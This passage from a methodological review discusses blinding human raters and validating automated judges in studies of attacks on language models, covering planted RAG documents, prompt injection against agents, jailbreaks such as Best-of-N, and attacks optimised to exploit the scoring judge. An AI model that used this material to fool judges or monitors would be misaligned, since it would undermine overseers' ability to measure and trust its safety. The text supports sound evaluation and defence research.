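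Jung and colleagues gave their raters less information. Three people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, saw each question, the correct answer, the attacker's wrong answer and the system's output. One question asks which band a musician belonged to when it entered the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The correct answer is Deep Purple, and the attacker's answer is Led Zeppelin. Seeing both names makes the task close to matching, although few people would spot the error unaided. The raters' majority vote agreed with the judge about whether the attack succeeded on an average of 93.29% of answers, ranging from 89% to 98% depending on the defence. Agreement about whether the output gave the correct answer averaged 96.43%.

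Raters who don't know the attacker's goal may flag errors that have nothing to do with the attack. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested automated judges on RAG answers, some of which had adopted a planted false claim. The judges also flagged answers labeled as avoiding the claim. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 contained some other real error, two were mislabeled, and one was unclear. Similarly, suppose the Ellerby depot closed in 1958 and an attacker wants the assistant to say 1931. A rater looking for any error would flag "1957" as readily as "1931", but only "1931" is a success for the attacker.

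### When the rater and the judge are both fooled

A missing answer key can do more damage than a missing goal, because the error may go unnoticed. Suppose the assistant confidently replies that the depot closed in 1931 after the council withdrew its subsidy. A rater who knows nothing about Ellerby has no reason to object, and an automated judge with the same information may not object either.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 attacked answers give the attacker's year and the other 60 are correct. The rater and the judge each accept all 60 correct answers and 32 of the 40 false ones, so both report an attack success rate of 8% when the true rate is 40%. If the same 32 false answers fool both of them, they agree on every item and kappa is 1. If they miss false answers independently, they still agree on about 87 of the 100 items, but kappa is only 0.13. A low kappa can therefore reveal independent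 errors, but kappa can still be perfect when the errors share a cause.

There is good evidence that fluent text can fool automated judges. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) collected 142 outputs about rare medical cases, all of which expert physicians had scored as failures. It gave four automated judges the case, the scoring rubric, the full output and the correct diagnosis. The judges passed between 47.9% and 100% of these failures. In one case, the model's reasoning contained signs of a blockage at the stomach's outlet, but its final answer named a blockage in the small intestine. The judges gave it full marks, so giving judges the correct answer evidently does not guarantee that they will use it.

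The physicians were bound to catch these errors, because the 142 cases included only outputs that had not convinced them. The study therefore can't show how often experts and judges are fooled together. Clinicians had also identified the correct diagnosis for each case when preparing the material. A rater hired for an afternoon and given no answer key would probably be easier to fool.

Blinded raters sometimes do very well with only the text. For *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that process audio, raters labelled 500 responses as safe or unsafe without knowing the model, whether a defence was in use, or the judge's label. They labelled 43 responses safe that the judge had labelled unsafe, and only 3 the other way round. In all 43, the model had refused the request and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. The raters could see this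 in the response, but they couldn't have worked out a depot's closing date that way. Raters therefore need a key mainly when the outcome depends on facts outside the text.

Rechecking only the responses on which raters disagree is unlikely to find errors they share. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), people scored 11,100 responses, nearly all from jailbreak attempts, from 1 to 10 for safety. A response went to two more raters only if the scores from the first rater and two automated judges differed by more than 2 points. The additional raters did not see the judges' scores, which protected their independence, but a response that fooled the first rater and both judges equally would never have reached them. Having better-informed raters rescore a random sample of the responses that were not rechecked would give some idea of how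 common such errors are.

Researchers can also test whether raters need a given piece of information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares an automated judge's reports with and without access to the source material that the output was supposed to follow. The model, instructions and rubric are identical, so any difference beyond chance comes from the material. The same design would work with two randomly assigned groups of human raters, one with the answer key and one without.

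### Separating the outcome from the status

Raters can see information that they need to apply the definition of success if it can appear in the same form on every item, including the clean ones, because seeing it then does not change the probability that an item was attacked.

| Information | Needed to judge the outcome? | Same form for clean items? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes, if success depends on the facts | Yes |
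| Attacker's target answer | Yes, if the goal is a specific falsehood | Yes, if attached to both versions of the question |
| Original harmful request | Yes, for most jailbreaks | Yes |
| Altered form of the request | Sometimes | No |
| Planted document | Rarely | No |
| Name of the attack method | No | No |

**Raters need the same goal and answer key for every item.** In the depot example, raters would see both 1958 and 1931 beside every answer to the question, whether or not the run was attacked. If a clean answer gave 1931, it would count towards the rate at which the error occurs without an attack. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) combined an answer key with blinding by having participants compare 620 responses from ten models with reference answers in a spreadsheet that hid the models' names. The blinding had a weakness, because the participants had collected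 the responses themselves and might have remembered some of them.

The wording of the question matters too. Jung and colleagues asked their raters whether the attack succeeded, which would be odd to ask about a clean answer. "Does the output give this answer?" would suit attacked and clean answers alike. For matching tasks, raters don't need to know which answer is correct. The form could list 1931 and 1958 in random order and ask which one the response endorses, with "both" and "neither" as other options. The researchers could then apply the answer key themselves.

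A success condition can also include more information than raters need. In *Who Pays the Price?*, the judging instructions for one attack stated that an agent would be very unlikely to cancel the purchase without the malicious review. The human raters applied the same criteria as the judge. Such a statement encourages a rater to blame the attack for any cancellation. The researchers could instead measure how often agents cancel in runs without the attack.

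Withholding the injected text would not have blinded these raters, because the text also appears in the record of what the agent read. For attacks on purchases, the researchers could have shown only the completed orders and the condition to check. That would hide the attack status from raters who saw a mix of attacked and unattacked runs, but they would need the full record to judge erratic behaviour.

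Someone has to prepare an extract like this. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014) warn in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* that a blinded committee can still be biased if it relies on a summary written by someone who knows the treatment. It is safer to have a program extract the orders, and to write the answer key before running the attacks. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an outside rater worked from a form that left out the experimental condition's name and the result of an automatic filter, so the blinding did not depend on the rater following an instruction.

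Raters of a jailbreak response need the original request to know what harmful help the attacker wanted. They don't need the altered version, which also reveals the attack method. In Lin and colleagues' data, success rates based on human labels ranged from 4.9% for unaltered requests to 58.8% for an attack spread over several messages, so a rater who recognised that attack would have good reason to expect success. The raters read the request with each response but scored only the response. Lin and colleagues do not specify whether the raters saw the original request or the altered one.

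If an attack disguises a request as a question about history and raters see only the original request, the response may look irrelevant even though it contains the help the attacker wanted. Raters would need an instruction to judge whether the content would help with the original request, whatever form it takes. In a long conversation, the harmful content may also be spread over several replies, so raters need to see all the model's replies, even if the attacker's messages stay hidden.

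*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reported that people were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning that it was probably in African American English. Learning the author's likely race had a similar effect. Dialect matters because the same words can be an insult in one dialect and friendly in another. The author's race is more like attack status, since it identifies where the words came from, but it is also a clue to the dialect. The ratings therefore can't show whether people understood the tweets better or just became more lenient. In an attack study, information that affects the meaning of the words should go with every item. If Ellerby's old records use "the line was lifted" to mean that a tram service had ended, all the raters should have that definition.

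Sometimes raters can't avoid learning the status. Kahan and colleagues describe two medical trials with this problem. In one, on blood transfusion for bleeding in the upper gut, every doctor in a hospital knew which treatment its patients received. The researchers counted further bleeding only if an internal examination or procedure confirmed it, and left out judgements about symptoms, accepting that this might miss a few cases in patients too ill for the procedure.

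The other trial concerned fluid around the lungs. If an X-ray showed fluid filling at least a third of the space, the patient's own doctor could order another drainage procedure. Otherwise, that doctor had to agree on the decision with a colleague who did not know which treatment the patient had received. An attack study could divide its items similarly. Raters who know the attack status would label clear cases by a strict rule and send borderline ones to someone who sees only the answer and the success condition.

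### Revealing information in stages

Some information is useful to a rater but also likely to bias them. A planted document might explain an odd phrase in an answer, but it also reveals that the item was attacked. Researchers can use such information and still keep the blinded judgement through a staged reveal, in which raters record a label before seeing the information and rate again afterwards.

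The procedure comes from forensic science. A fingerprint examiner who has already seen a suspect's print may start to find its features in a smudged print from a crime scene. In 2015, Dror and colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses and documents the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's. The examiner can then revise the analysis only within limits and must record any changes.

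An invented record for the original depot answer, which said that accounts differ and some records suggest the late 1950s, might look like this:

| Stage | New information | Label | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question, answer and definition of "evasive" | Evasive | Low | No year given |
| 2 | Correct year: 1958 | Not evasive | Medium | "Late 1950s" is roughly right |
| 3 | Item was attacked; text of the planted document | Evasive | High | "Accounts differ" comes from the document |

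The first change is about the outcome, because the rater learned that part of the answer was accurate. The second is about the cause, because the document explains why the assistant hedged. The answer is no more evasive than it was at stage 2, so the stage 2 label is the one to use in the main analysis.

The changes across a whole pool show how much the reveal affected the result. Suppose that at stage 2 raters label 40 of 100 attacked answers and 15 of 100 clean ones as evasive. After learning which answers were attacked, they change 12 attacked answers to "evasive" and 2 to "not evasive". Among the clean answers, they change 1 to "evasive" and 6 to "not evasive". The totals become 50 and 10, so the gap grows from 25 percentage points to 40. The raters' written reasons help to show how many changes came from new evidence about the answers and how many from a new expectation.

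The 15-point increase may understate the effect of knowing the status, because raters can be reluctant to change a label they have already given. Randomly assigning raters to know the status or not would avoid this problem, but the staged version needs fewer people and shows which answers' labels changed.

Every rater should finish the blinded stage for the whole pool before anyone learns the attack status of any item. Forensic examiners can finish one case before starting the next, but if the status were revealed item by item in a rating pool, a rater who learned that "accounts differ" came from a planted document would recognise the phrase in later answers.

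Researchers have also used a staged reveal in AI evaluation, mainly to hide automated scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark based on business-school cases, raters write at least three grading criteria before they see the model's answer, which stops them from adapting the criteria to an answer they like. They then grade the answer against their own criteria before seeing any automated score. They have an expert's solution as an answer key throughout.

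*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, calls a rater's label an "endorsement" if the rater could see the machine's verdict and a "measurement" if the verdict was hidden. An endorsement means that a clinician checked the verdict and did not object. The paper marks every rate as one or the other. It also discloses that the rater was a physician author who had designed the instruments being graded and knew the study's claims. Hiding the verdict does not remove that conflict.

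The order of questions can serve a similar purpose. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) ran a contest to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Trained raters first judged whether the image was safe, then identified the attack technique on a later page, so the question about technique could not influence their safety judgment for that item. But the prompt appeared beside the image from the start, so a suspicious prompt could still influence that judgment.

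### Consent and warnings

Rating adversarial content can harm raters. *Locating Risk* (2025) cites research that found secondary trauma, burnout, post-traumatic stress disorder and changes in belief among people who do this kind of work for AI developers. Changes in belief are a particular concern in studies of poisoned documents, because much of the material is false and some of it is persuasive.

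The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for research in the United States, allows researchers to withhold information from participants under three conditions. Withholding it must be truly necessary for the research, the undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and there must be a plan for debriefing participants when appropriate. Researchers can meet these conditions when they hide which items were attacked, but usually not when they hide that some items are harmful or false, because raters need to know about that risk before they agree to take part.

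Raters can also consent to the blinding. US federal rules exempt certain low-risk behavioural studies from full ethics review, but a study that deceives participants about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agreed in advance to being unaware or misled. A consent form for an attack study could likewise explain that the researchers will not identify the attacked items until the rating is over.

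The other contents of a typical consent form rarely threaten the blinding. The 31 raters in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) read about the study's purpose, its expected length, the possibility of sensitive content and their right to withdraw at any time without penalty. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) adds that people should know how researchers will use their data, and that pay should reflect the risks of the work. Researchers can do all of this without revealing whether any particular item was attacked.

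A general warning could read: "Some of these answers are false, and some may contain offensive language or harmful instructions. Some come from tests in which we tried to make the system misbehave. We will tell you which ones after everyone has finished. You can skip any item or stop at any time without losing pay." Every rater reads it before starting, and a short reminder can appear on every page.

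Such a warning probably lowers raters' threshold for flagging all items, which matters more for a single attack success rate than for a comparison with clean answers. It may also prompt some raters to look up claims they doubt, which could improve their labels but would make the ratings depend on who checked. Researchers can reduce the need for checking by providing an answer key.

Warnings on individual items are more likely to unblind raters. Suppose a filter adds a warning to 60% of attacked answers and 10% of clean ones. In a pool with equal numbers of each, an item with a warning has an 86% chance of being attacked. Quaye and colleagues avoided this problem by blurring every image until the rater clicked on it. A study of text could hide every answer until the rater clicks a button.

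### Skipping items

The right to skip items protects raters but can bias the results. Suppose an attack succeeds in 40 of 100 cases, and raters skip 10 of the successes because they are upsetting. The measured success rate is then 30 out of 90, or 33%, instead of 40%. Researchers can pass skipped items to another willing rater and report the number skipped separately for attacked and clean items. It would also help to ask raters which subjects they want to avoid before they see any answers.

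*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limiting daily exposure to harmful content, sharing difficult tasks across a team and offering mental health resources. Lin and colleagues recommend briefing raters and giving them a way to escalate especially severe cases. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), people labelled potentially hateful posts and discussed their experiences. The paper argues that researchers should count emotional labour as a burden on the workers. Blinding can add to that burden if researchers include more harmful items just to balance the pool, but clean items don't have to be upsetting.

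### Debriefing after false content

Raters who have read false answers should be given the correct ones before they leave. Telling them only that some of the material was false does little to help them decide what to forget. Specific corrections are better, although people sometimes keep relying on a false claim after learning that it was wrong. Raters in the study by Jung and colleagues saw the correct answer beside each output, so they had the correction while reading the error. In studies like this, an answer key protects the raters and makes their labels more accurate.

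If raters didn't have the answer key, researchers can send them the correct answers to all the questions as soon as they finish or withdraw. Telling a rater that a depot closed in 1958, for example, does not reveal whether anyone planted a document about it. Researchers can wait to disclose the attack status until the last rater has submitted final labels, in case raters who have finished talk to those who haven't.

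## What agreement with blinded raters shows about an automated score

Researchers compare the raters' labels with the automated judge's verdicts on the same items. They often report a single figure, such as 93% agreement, and then use the judge to score thousands of answers that nobody has read. The figure's meaning depends on how the researchers chose the items and whether the raters had already seen the judge's verdicts.

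### Measures of agreement

Suppose that blinded raters and a judge have each labelled 100 answers from the Ellerby assistant:

| | Raters: evasive | Raters: not evasive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: evasive | 36 | 12 |
| Judge: not evasive | 4 | 48 |

The judge and the raters give the same label to 84 of the 100 answers (36 + 48), or 84%. Precision is the share of the answers the judge labels evasive that the raters also label evasive, which is 36 of 48, or 0.75. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the answers the raters label evasive that the judge also labels evasive, which is 36 of 40, or 0.90. The judge's false-positive rate is 12 of 60, or 0.20.

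Kappa allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters label 40% of the answers evasive, and the judge labels 48%. If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.40 × 0.48 + 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.504 of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.504) ÷ (1 − 0.504), or 0.68.

Correlation suits scores on a scale, such as the 0-to-5 ratings in *CHASE*. It measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the raters' scores. A judge that scored every response one point too high would have a correlation of 1 without ever matching the raters. It would also put too many responses over any fixed threshold for success.

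Percent agreement and kappa don't show which way a judge errs. If the judge in the table had missed 12 evasive answers and wrongly flagged 4, agreement would still be 84% and kappa would be 0.66, but the judge would report a rate of 32% instead of 48%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports which way its judge erred. The judge matched the two raters 94.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90, and its few mistakes all overstated the attacks' success. When a paper tests a defence, errors in this direction mean the defence probably works at least as well as reported.

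*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that agreement with a gold standard is often called validity, and agreement between two raters without one is often called reliability. If the human labels in an attack study are doubtful, a high kappa between them and the automated score shows only that two fallible sources tend to agree.

### Kappa and prevalence

Kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose two raters agree on 92 of 100 items. If each calls half the items successful attacks, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. If each calls 95 of the 100 successful, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa falls to (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16.

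The low figure is informative, although statisticians call this a paradox. In the second case, the raters agree that 91 attacks succeeded and one failed, and they split on the other eight. They agree on only one of the nine attacks that either of them called a failure, so there is little evidence that they can recognise a failed attack. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa against prevalence for several levels of rater accuracy and finds that the drop becomes evident once prevalence passes 60%. Many attacks have success rates above that, and others have very low ones, so kappas from different attacks are hard to compare. Publishing the full two-by-two table avoids the problem, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it.

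*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that kappa tends to be higher when raters use all the categories about equally often. A team that validates its judge on equal numbers of successes and failures may therefore report a higher kappa than it would have found in a random sample, even if the judge's error rates are the same in both.

### What blinding adds to the comparison

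If blinded raters agree with an automated judge, it isn't because they copied its verdicts or knew which items were attacked. But the raters and the judge may both make the same mistake, such as accepting a fluent but false answer. Blinding removes one source of error from the human labels, but raters can still be careless, misinformed or working from a poor definition of success.

Blinding can lower agreement while improving the labels. Suppose 20 of 100 attacked answers are borderline, and everyone agrees about the other 80. A judge whose prompt reveals the attack calls all 20 evasive. Raters who also know about the attack call 16 of them evasive, so they agree with the judge on 96 answers. Blinded raters call only 8 evasive, so agreement drops to 88. If the blinded raters are more accurate, the lower figure measures the judge's accuracy better.

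That judge also has a different task from the blinded raters, because it assesses whether the attack influenced the answer and they assess whether the answer is evasive. It might score the depot answer as a successful attack because "accounts differ" echoes the planted document, while a rater who sees only the answer accepts "the late 1950s" as roughly right. Their disagreement wouldn't show that either had made a mistake. *Who Pays the Price?* avoided this mismatch by giving raters everything the judge received. When raters have to be blind, researchers can blind the judge to the same details.

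### Approving a score instead of giving one

Researchers sometimes show raters the judge's score and ask whether they agree with it. Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method in *RobustMAD* and explained why. Their benchmark tests small models on industrial inspection, not attacks. The models answer questions about photographs of products, such as whether a bottle is damaged. GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, comprehensiveness, relevance and style, and gave an overall score.

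Five experts saw the correct answer, the model's answer, and the judge's score and explanation for 370 questions. They marked each score "y" or "n" and agreed with 93.8%. The researchers had considered having experts score the answers blind, and accepted that this would minimise anchoring to the judge's score. They decided against it because giving five related scores per answer is tiring and repetitive, and a sample small enough to keep the experts attentive might be too small to be useful.

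In the terms of the clinical-notes study described earlier, the 93.8% is an endorsement rate rather than a measurement, so it is hard to compare with agreement between independent scores. In one example, a model's answer mentioned a chip in a bottle's rim but not its location, and the judge gave it 4 out of 5 overall. An expert who would have given it 3 or 5 might well accept a 4 as reasonable. Disagreeing also took more work, because experts had to give a reason only when they answered "n".

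To reduce anchoring, Arunan and colleagues used experts who had not helped write or check the correct answers. This kept the experts from defending their own work, but they still saw the judge's score before forming an opinion. Asking only for the overall score would have made blind scoring less demanding, reducing the number of blind scores needed from 1,850 to 370.

### INFUSE: one study, two judges

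*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid the automated judge's output from its human raters. The benchmark tests AI agents that carry out computing tasks, such as fixing a program, while reading files or other material that contains an attacker's instructions. It covers 40 tasks, 56 attacks and 19 models. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the record of each run and decided whether the attack had compromised the agent, giving an average attack success rate of 19.6%.

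Three raters checked 219 runs. For each one, they saw the agent's legitimate task, the injected instruction and the transcript. They chose between "complied", "recognized-and-refused" and "unaffected", using rules that matched the judge's. They could not see the judge's output, and the researchers used a program to check the rating materials for leaked labels. The paper calls the study blinded, but the raters were blind only to the judge's verdicts. They knew that every run included an attack because they could see the injected instruction.

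The raters produced 624 labels. Every run had at least two, 186 had three, and 3 runs remained tied. The researchers compared the raters' consensus with GPT-4o-mini alone and with the majority vote of a committee made up of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Comparison | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with one another | 0.851 | | |
| Committee with the raters' consensus | 0.918 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
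| GPT-4o-mini alone with the raters' consensus | 0.527 | 0.706 | 0.600 |

The kappa of 0.918 is impressive, but it is for the committee, while the 19.6% success rate comes from GPT-4o-mini alone. Nguyen and colleagues report both kappas side by side, but a reader who remembered only the higher one would trust the main result too much.

The committee's kappa with the raters' consensus is also higher than the raters' kappa with one another, but this doesn't mean the committee is better than a person. A consensus is less affected by individual mistakes than a single rater's labels are, so it is easier to match. A fairer test would compare each rater, and then the committee, with the consensus of the remaining raters.

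GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs that the raters labelled "complied". It also flagged some runs that the raters thought were uncompromised, which partly offset the misses. Its labels gave a compromise rate of 23.7% in this sample, compared with 27.9% for the raters. A judge that is unreliable on individual runs can still give a total close to the raters' total, but only if its two kinds of error happen to be about equally common.

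The sample was harder than usual because the researchers chose 100 of the runs for having divided the committee and drew only the other 119 at random within groups. When the three judges scored a broader sample of 2,996 runs, they disagreed on only 9.1%. GPT-4o-mini would probably have a higher kappa in an ordinary random sample, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that estimates for the whole benchmark require reweighting. GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency also limits how well it could agree with anyone. When the researchers had it score 388 runs a second time, it gave the same verdict on only 90.2% of them.

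### Judges that score jailbreaks

Two other studies from 2026 found much larger errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels on four models' responses to plain harmful requests and four types of jailbreak. Raters saw the original request and the response, which they scored from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They did not see the altered request, which would have been the clearest sign of the attack method. The paper describes no other blinding, and the researchers labelled 2,370 of the responses themselves.

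An automated judge had already flagged every one of these responses as harmful. The raters agreed about only 1,437 of them, or about 22%. (The paper attaches 78% to this number, but it has swapped the two percentages.)

Labelling only flagged responses saved the researchers from reading thousands of obvious refusals. It also means that the labels show the precision of that first judge but not its recall, because nobody checked the responses that it had passed as safe. The 22% also depends on how the attacks work. One of them, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and each response is another chance for a false alarm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the formula for independent errors. With a false-positive rate of f and K attempts,

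chance of at least one false success = 1 − (1 − f)^K

Even a judge that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless responses would have a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 1,000 attempts. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack before they corrected for the judge's precision, but was the weakest afterward.

They then tested four other judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, and the judges did only slightly better than guessing. On several types of request, the judges nearly all agreed with each other but consistently disagreed with the raters. These are serious failures, but the test was unusually difficult. Every harmless response in it had already been misclassified by one judge, and most of the easy refusals had been removed. The "coin flip" in the title therefore describes how judges perform on difficult cases,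 and probably not on a random sample of responses.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, was able to measure recall too, because all 596 responses in that audit had human labels whether or not a judge flagged them. The labels came from an existing dataset, in which three people had rated each response. Gao does not describe what those raters knew about the attacks. The reported figures imply that 270 of the responses, or 45%, were harmful, and from this we can work out the success rate that each judge would have reported:

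| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same responses could therefore have a success rate from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The three general-purpose language models had high precision, so a team that checked only their positive verdicts would have thought them accurate. This is why a validation sample needs to include responses that the judge called failures. All three are small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

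Gao also tested whether harmless additions could change a verdict. Putting a sentence of refusal before a harmful response changed between 39% and 88% of the language models' correct "harmful" verdicts to "harmless", but almost none of the trained classifier's. Two people independently labelled 80 responses whose verdicts had changed after additions like this. They agreed on 75, and the other five turned out to be harmful too. In two of those five, the refusal sentence had misled one of the people just as it had misled the judges. This is direct evidence that independent human raters can share an automated judge's mistake.

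Gao left out kappa for this check because nearly all the responses were harmful, which would have made kappa uninformative. The raters had also labelled 12 responses already known to be harmful; one rater recognised all 12 and the other recognised 11. Known cases like these are a useful supplement when one label is rare, but the check also needed known harmless responses to show that the raters weren't simply calling everything harmful.

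### Correcting a success rate

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct the success rate it reports. An earlier section gave the reported rate, for a sensitivity of s, a false-positive rate of f and a true rate of t, as

reported rate = f + (s − f) × t

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives

true rate = (judge rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

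This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this form of it for automated judges and notes that the judge must do better than random guessing.

The judge from the first table has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. If it flags 60% of attacked answers, the corrected success rate is (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.57.

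The correction relies on the human labels, so any bias in them affects the result. Suppose the validation sample contains 100 failed attacks, and the judge wrongly flags 20 of them. Raters who know that the answers were attacked might give the attacker the benefit of the doubt and label about half of those 20 as successes. The judge's false-positive rate would then appear to be about 0.10, and its sensitivity would change little. The corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 62.5%. The judge would also look more accurate than it is, so the researchers would see no sign of the bias in their results.

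Gao and Schwinn and colleagues both use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does not add back missed successes. In the example, precision among the attacked answers is about 0.86, so the simpler method gives 51% instead of 57%. The shortfall is small when recall is high. But for Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's audit, the correction would slightly lower a rate of 8% that was already far too low. Precision also changes with the success rate, so researchers shouldn't reuse the value from one attack for another.

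### When error rates differ between attacks

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are easier to carry over, but only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on each attack. Suppose attack A truly succeeds 50% of the time and attack B 40%. On A's responses, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, so it marks 40% of them as successful. On B's responses, the rates are 0.90 and 0.20, so it marks 48% as successful, and the weaker attack appears stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that such reversals are possible. If researchers validated the judge only on B and used those error rates to correct both results, they would get 29% for A and 40% for B, which together are further from the truth than the uncorrected figures.

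Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a judge to compare two models' answers to exam questions and found that, in real data, applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The correction divides by Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. J is 0.70 in the example, but for one of Fiedler's judges on biology questions it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before relying on a correction.

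For an attack study, this means validating the judge separately on each attack and on clean answers, which takes many more labels. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) checked an automated verifier against 200 labels from the paper's first author and found 93% agreement and a kappa of 0.85. The 200 responses came from 25 attack categories, about eight per category. Seven of the verifier's ten false alarms were in two categories, so its error rates probably vary by category, but eight responses are far too few to estimate them.

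### Confidence intervals and sample size

A corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because the error rates used to correct it are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. If a judge flags 60% of 1,000 attacked answers, the usual 95% margin of error is 3 percentage points. With error rates estimated from 100 successes and 100 failures, the margin around the corrected rate of 57% is about 8 points under the paper's method. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of answers, the margin would still be nearly 7 points, and reducing it further would require more human labels.

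In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.30 labels 30% of responses positive. The corrected rate is zero, since false alarms alone would produce that many positives. Getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. To reduce the number of labels needed, the researchers propose using a small pilot to decide how many successes and failures to include.

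Another approach, prediction-powered inference, takes the success rate that raters found in the validation sample and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's rates on the full set and on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was weak. It generally still requires separate validation, with human labels for each model compared.

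Some researchers use disagreement between judges as a rough margin of error. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, studied which features of an image help it get past a model's safety rules. The attack success rates differed by roughly 10 percentage points between judges, so for effects of about that size they emphasise only the direction. The one effect they could trace to a single measured feature was 12 points. The precaution is sensible, but it would miss any error that all the judges share.

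None of these intervals allows for bias in the human labels. Lee and colleagues say that they treat human evaluation as the truth. With 100 successes and 100 failures, the 5-point error from unblinded labels in the earlier example would be smaller than the margin of error. With 1,000 of each and 10,000 answers scored by the judge, the interval around the biased estimate would run from about 60% to 65% and exclude the true rate of 57%.

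## A close reading of one double-blind check from 2026

Zhang and colleagues studied an attack that makes RAG systems give fluent but noncommittal answers, much like the depot answer. In one example, a user asks where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. The clean system answers Bass Lake, California. The attacked system mentions Bass Lake and two other lakes, and advises the user to consult several sources because the records are inconsistent.

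The paper appeared as a preprint in April 2026 and at a major language-technology conference in July. In both versions, Zhang and colleagues describe a human check of their automated judge and call it "double-blind". The description is one paragraph and a table, and readers can learn more about the check from the numbers than from the text.

### Four raters and a five-point scale

The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial language model. It scored each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5, and explicit refusals scored below 2. Answers that stayed on topic but avoided the key facts scored from 2.0 to 3.5 and were called "soft failures". The attack success rate was the share of answers in that range. The judge gave the clean Bass Lake answer 5.0 and the attacked one 2.8.

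For the human check, the researchers drew 50 items at random from each of three datasets: Natural Questions (factual questions), FiQA (financial advice) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Four graduate students with a background in language processing scored the answers on the same scale, without knowing each answer's attack status.

| Dataset | Judge's success rate | Raters' success rate | Correlation with judge | Kappa among raters |
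|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94% | 96.5% ± 1.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| FiQA | 96% | 94.5% ± 4.97 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 91.8% ± 1.73 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The researchers conclude that the judge is reliable enough for large-scale use. They note that its success rates differ from the raters' by at most 2.5 percentage points, which they describe as within 1.5 standard deviations of the human ratings. For Natural Questions, the difference is slightly more than that (2.5 ÷ 1.65 = 1.52). The test is also odd because it is easier to pass when the raters disagree with one another. FiQA passes by the widest margin, and its raters had by far the largest spread.

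### The same model guided the attack

Human ratings were especially important in this study because GPT-4.1 mini was used both to develop the attack and to score the final results. For each question, the model scored the answers that candidate documents produced, and the search favoured candidates whose answers scored close to 3. Such a search can succeed by making answers less useful or by finding answers that GPT-4.1 mini underrates.

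*A Coin Flip for Safety* calls the second possibility "judge hacking". Best-of-N can exploit the judge's mistakes by chance, while an attack that uses the judge's scores to improve itself is directly rewarded for exploiting them. In that study, human ratings of the jailbreaks' harmfulness did not clearly rise as the attacks were optimised.

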